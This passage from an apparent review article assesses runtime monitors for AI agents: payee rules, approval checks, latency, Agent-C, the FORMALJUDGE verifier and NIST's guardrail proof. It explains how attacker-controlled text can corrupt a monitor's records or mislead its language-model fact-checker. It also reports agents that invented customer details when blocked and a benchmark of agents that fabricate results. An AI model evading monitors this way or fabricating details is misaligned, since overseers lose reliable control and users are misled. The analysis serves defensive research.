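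A rule that uses more of the history did better. It allows a transfer only if the payee appeared earlier in the user's account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it lowered the alarm rate on ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The alarm rates come from only 25 runs, though in 700 ordinary banking runs by various models, the rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

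The payee rule is only as reliable as the monitor's record of known payees. An attacker may control some of the text the agent reads, so the monitor must not treat that text as account data. Kekatos and colleagues made the record safer by accepting a payee only from the answer to a lookup the agent had requested. This stopped the kind of manipulation they tested and left detection and false alarms unchanged. Without such manipulation, the safer rule and the original behave identically, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference.

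None of the three collections includes real timestamps, so a rule such as "send data only within 24 hours of consent" could be tested only on logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves. They recommend that benchmarks record 12 items for each event, including its time, the source of the data and any approval. The agent also has to give people a chance to approve its actions. In τ-bench, a collection in which agents must ask customers before changing an order or booking, 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the change. In STAC, only 0.6% of runs contain an approval before the harmful step.

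### Delay and unfinished tasks

Replaying a recording of an agent can't show what the agent would do after a monitor blocked it. In May 2026, Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and found little evidence on the downsides of intervention. Of six enforcement systems, only AgentSpec had a reported delay in milliseconds, and that figure was for checking one rule. None of the studies measured the delay for a whole task. A few milliseconds are probably negligible next to the time a language model takes to choose an action, but waiting for a person's approval could take hours.

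Lost task success may be a bigger problem. In one τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer details and tried again, so they got stuck. The study used two fairly small models, which might have failed many of the tasks even without a monitor, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how much the monitor reduced task success.

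Agents, like cars, need a good fallback, and stopping is often safe but not always. An agent that cancels a customer's old flight and then stops before booking the new one leaves the customer worse off. A system called Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of stopping the agent. According to Dantas and colleagues, it raised the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. They give this evidence and the τ-bench result their lowest certainty rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

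Someone also has to write the rules. Language models can help, but they may write a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, and a monitor will still enforce it. In a test of translation into a formal planning language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, so newer ones may do much better.

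### Truth, advice and a second language model

The five rules caught so few of the unsafe records in R-Judge because many of those records involve misinformation, bad advice or private information in free text. "Take two tablets every four hours" can be good advice for one medicine or patient and dangerous for another. A verifier would need a formula that separates harmful texts from harmless ones for every reader and situation. A monitor has the same difficulty as one that guards a pedestrian detector, because it has no true answer to compare the output with.

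Software can still check some narrower requirements. A monitor can compare a price in an answer with the company's database, and a proof checker can confirm a formal mathematical proof. These checks work because an exact standard exists outside the language model.

Where none exists, developers can ask a second language model to supply the facts. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to break an instruction into small questions and answer them from the agent's record. A logic solver then combines the answers. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip for at most $800 with a hotel from the day of arrival. The flight and hotel cost $750, which is within budget, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the solver reports a violation.

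If the language model misread the arrival date as 15 March, the solver would reason correctly from the wrong date and conclude that the booking was fine, so the guarantee would no longer cover what the agent really did. Even if the model gets each fact right 97% of the time, independently of the others, a verdict that needs ten facts will have all of them right only about 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from the language model's choice of questions and its answers.

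The combination may still be better than asking a language model for an overall verdict. On a benchmark of agents that fabricate results, Zhou and colleagues report 90% to 97% accuracy for the combination, compared with 61% to 71% for the same language model alone. On a broader safety benchmark, the combination scored 72% to 84% and the model alone scored 53% to 72%. However, the "correct" verdicts came from a vote among three language models, one of which was also the judge in these tests. The figures therefore measure agreement with that panel, and a mistake the models share would count as a correct answer.

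Zhou and colleagues also exaggerate when they call the method immune to persuasion. The solver can't be persuaded, but the language model that supplies its facts has to interpret the agent's record and could be misled by it.

### What NIST's proof establishes

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced in June 2026 that a new proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent proof checker strong enough for basic arithmetic will be unable to verify some true statements.

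Vassilev calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and secure if it withstands attacks that try to change this behaviour. According to NIST's summary of the result, no fixed set of guardrails is "universally robust against adaptive adversarial prompts", meaning prompts that attackers adjust to the defence. A system that refused every prompt would let no attack through, but it wouldn't be aligned because it would also refuse acceptable prompts.

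This statement concerns robustness against all possible prompts. It doesn't measure how often guardrails fail in practice or how hard it is to find a prompt that defeats them. It also doesn't rule out guarantees about narrower properties. For example, the email monitor can block every outside message after the agent reads a confidential file, whatever the prompt, because its rule applies to the tool call and doesn't depend on whether the prompt is acceptable.

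The proof supports NIST's advice only indirectly. It gives a reason not to leave guardrails unchanged, but each updated set is fixed until the next update, so the same limit applies to it. How much protection the updates add depends on how quickly developers notice and respond to new attacks, which the theorem doesn't measure.
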